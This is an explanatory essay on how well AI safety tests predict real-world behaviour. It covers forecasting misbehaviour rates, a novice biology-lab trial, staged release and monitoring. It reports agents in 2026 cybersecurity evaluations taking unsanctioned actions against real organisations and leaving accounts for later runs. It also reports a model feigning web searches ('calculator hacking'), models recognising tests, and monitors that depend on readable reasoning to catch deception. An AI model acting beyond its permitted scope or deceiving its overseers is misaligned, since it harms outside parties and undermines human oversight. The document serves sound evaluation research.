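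The method was tested on several GPT-5 models. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. This is strong evidence that a test useful for finding failures can still be a poor guide to how common they will be.

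The new method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model was more accurate in 9 of 20 categories, and the new method was no better on average. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

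Williams and colleagues also distinguished between errors that arose because people used GPT-5.4 differently from its predecessor and errors that arose because the test software did not behave like the real product. In this case, the software mismatch mattered more than the change in use over time. It accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But the models were released within months of one another for similar uses, and the researchers warn that a sudden increase in a model's abilities might make past conversations a much poorer guide.

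### A biology trial that benchmarks did not predict

Tests can also overstate danger. AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because the models do so well on written tests. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this expertise in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The main measure was how many participants completed a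 core sequence of three tasks, which together represent part of the work of producing a virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by subject experts and highly accurate forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Neither written tests nor experts predicted this result. One reason may be that experts usually write the benchmark questions, in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often gave incorrect information. Laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not do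 better.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

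The result therefore supports only the conclusion that the benchmarks overstated how much the models of mid-2025 would help an untrained person complete the work. Hong and colleagues say it should not be used as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models, better tools and more skilled users could all increase the benefit. The gap also has little to do with prospective learning by the models, as much of it comes from the difficulty beginners have in using what a model writes.

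### Tests that reached real organisations

In most benchmarks, the agent's mistakes affect only the test environment. In 2026, they had effects outside it several times. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

A few days later, UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own, which Axios covered in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful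 and AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering the activity.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. The figure of 10 runs in 122 shows that some agents will act outside the intended scope if their environment allows it, but because of these test conditions it is not an estimate of how often the models would do the same for ordinary customers. Test designers need technical limits on what an agent can reach, because agents may not follow instructions about scope.

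Unlike a game, a live network also cannot be reset between runs, and restarting the agent does not undo the changes it made. Scientific American reports that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. One run could therefore alter the conditions of the next, so the 122 runs may not have been fully independent.

A sealed test environment is safer, but an AI system may recognise it more easily as a test, or it may leave out something important. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that highly realistic tests may carry the risks they are meant to detect. It argues that current tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous, for example if testers give agents goals that are unlikely to lead to serious harm and make harmful actions very difficult.

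Williams and colleagues give some support for this view. They replaced live software tools with a language model that imitated the tools' responses. A judge then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the imitating model could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past responses and read-only services, and 11.6% of the time without those resources. The judge was also a language model, so the result does not prove that every agent would be fooled. The simulation needed no permission to change anything outside the test.

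### Long tasks, changing goals and memory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic tests of AI agents' reliability are still limited and lack common standards. It adds that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so testing before deployment is inadequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses the same report, lists narrow tests, leaked test data and differences between testing and deployment as parts of this "evaluation gap".

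Outdated information is the problem closest to the Future Learning Collective's concern. The safety tests described here include few of the features that would reveal such problems. OpenAI's simulated deployment covers only the next reply. AISI's sabotage scenarios can involve long sequences of actions, but each scenario has its own task, and the agent carries no notes from one to the next.

*RT-Safe* (2026) compares agents in a simulated world that pauses while the model computes with agents in one that keeps moving. Collisions in which something ran into the waiting agent rose from zero to 34.31 per episode. These were impossible in the paused world, so that increase follows from the design. The more informative result is that collisions caused by the agent's own movements rose from 3.31 to 6.38, although the agents had instructions to take shorter steps in changing scenes. The task requires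 an agent to anticipate the next few seconds, but not to learn anything for a later task.

Longer tests are not always better. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something harmful in each hour of work, regardless of what happened before. A thousand separate one-hour tests would have the same 63% chance of exposing the problem as one 1,000-hour test, and would be easier to run. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of conversation instead of one brought no meaningful improvement. Long tests are necessary when the risk depends on the agent's history, as it might if the agent stores a mistaken rule in its notes or gradually gains access to more systems.

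Testers could check for this by comparing an agent that keeps its notes from job to job with a fresh copy that receives only the current rules. The first agent's manager might let it use a customer database and later withdraw that permission. If the agent still used the database and the fresh copy did not, the stored experience would have made the agent less safe. Testers could also test foresight by making permissions expire on a regular schedule and seeing whether the agent prepares for the next expiry. Good prospective learning would not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent with the wrong goal could use the schedule to get around the rules.

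### What staged release and monitoring add

Developers can also release a system to a small group and monitor it before widening access. This exposes the system to real users and real changes, and provides far more cases than most tests can. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. A large service might reach that number soon after release, but its users would then be exposed to the failure.

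The bank Nubank evaluates its customer-service agents both in simulation and with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank's simulator can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. Nubank still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers, so the simulator can quickly screen out many obvious faults without needing to predict exactly how well an agent will perform.

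Monitoring has to continue after the initial release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single GPT-5 deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, so it does not necessarily all reflect changes in how people use the models. Even so, a forecast that was accurate in the first week may not stay accurate.

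IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards after deployment because models can recognise many tests. It also asks policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable to people. Williams and colleagues warn that their graders often depend on written reasoning to detect deception, so monitoring would miss more deception if future models reasoned less openly. Staged release works best for harms common enough to show up early and mild enough to correct. It offers much less protection against rare, irreversible harms, because the first case that monitoring detects may already have caused disastrous damage.
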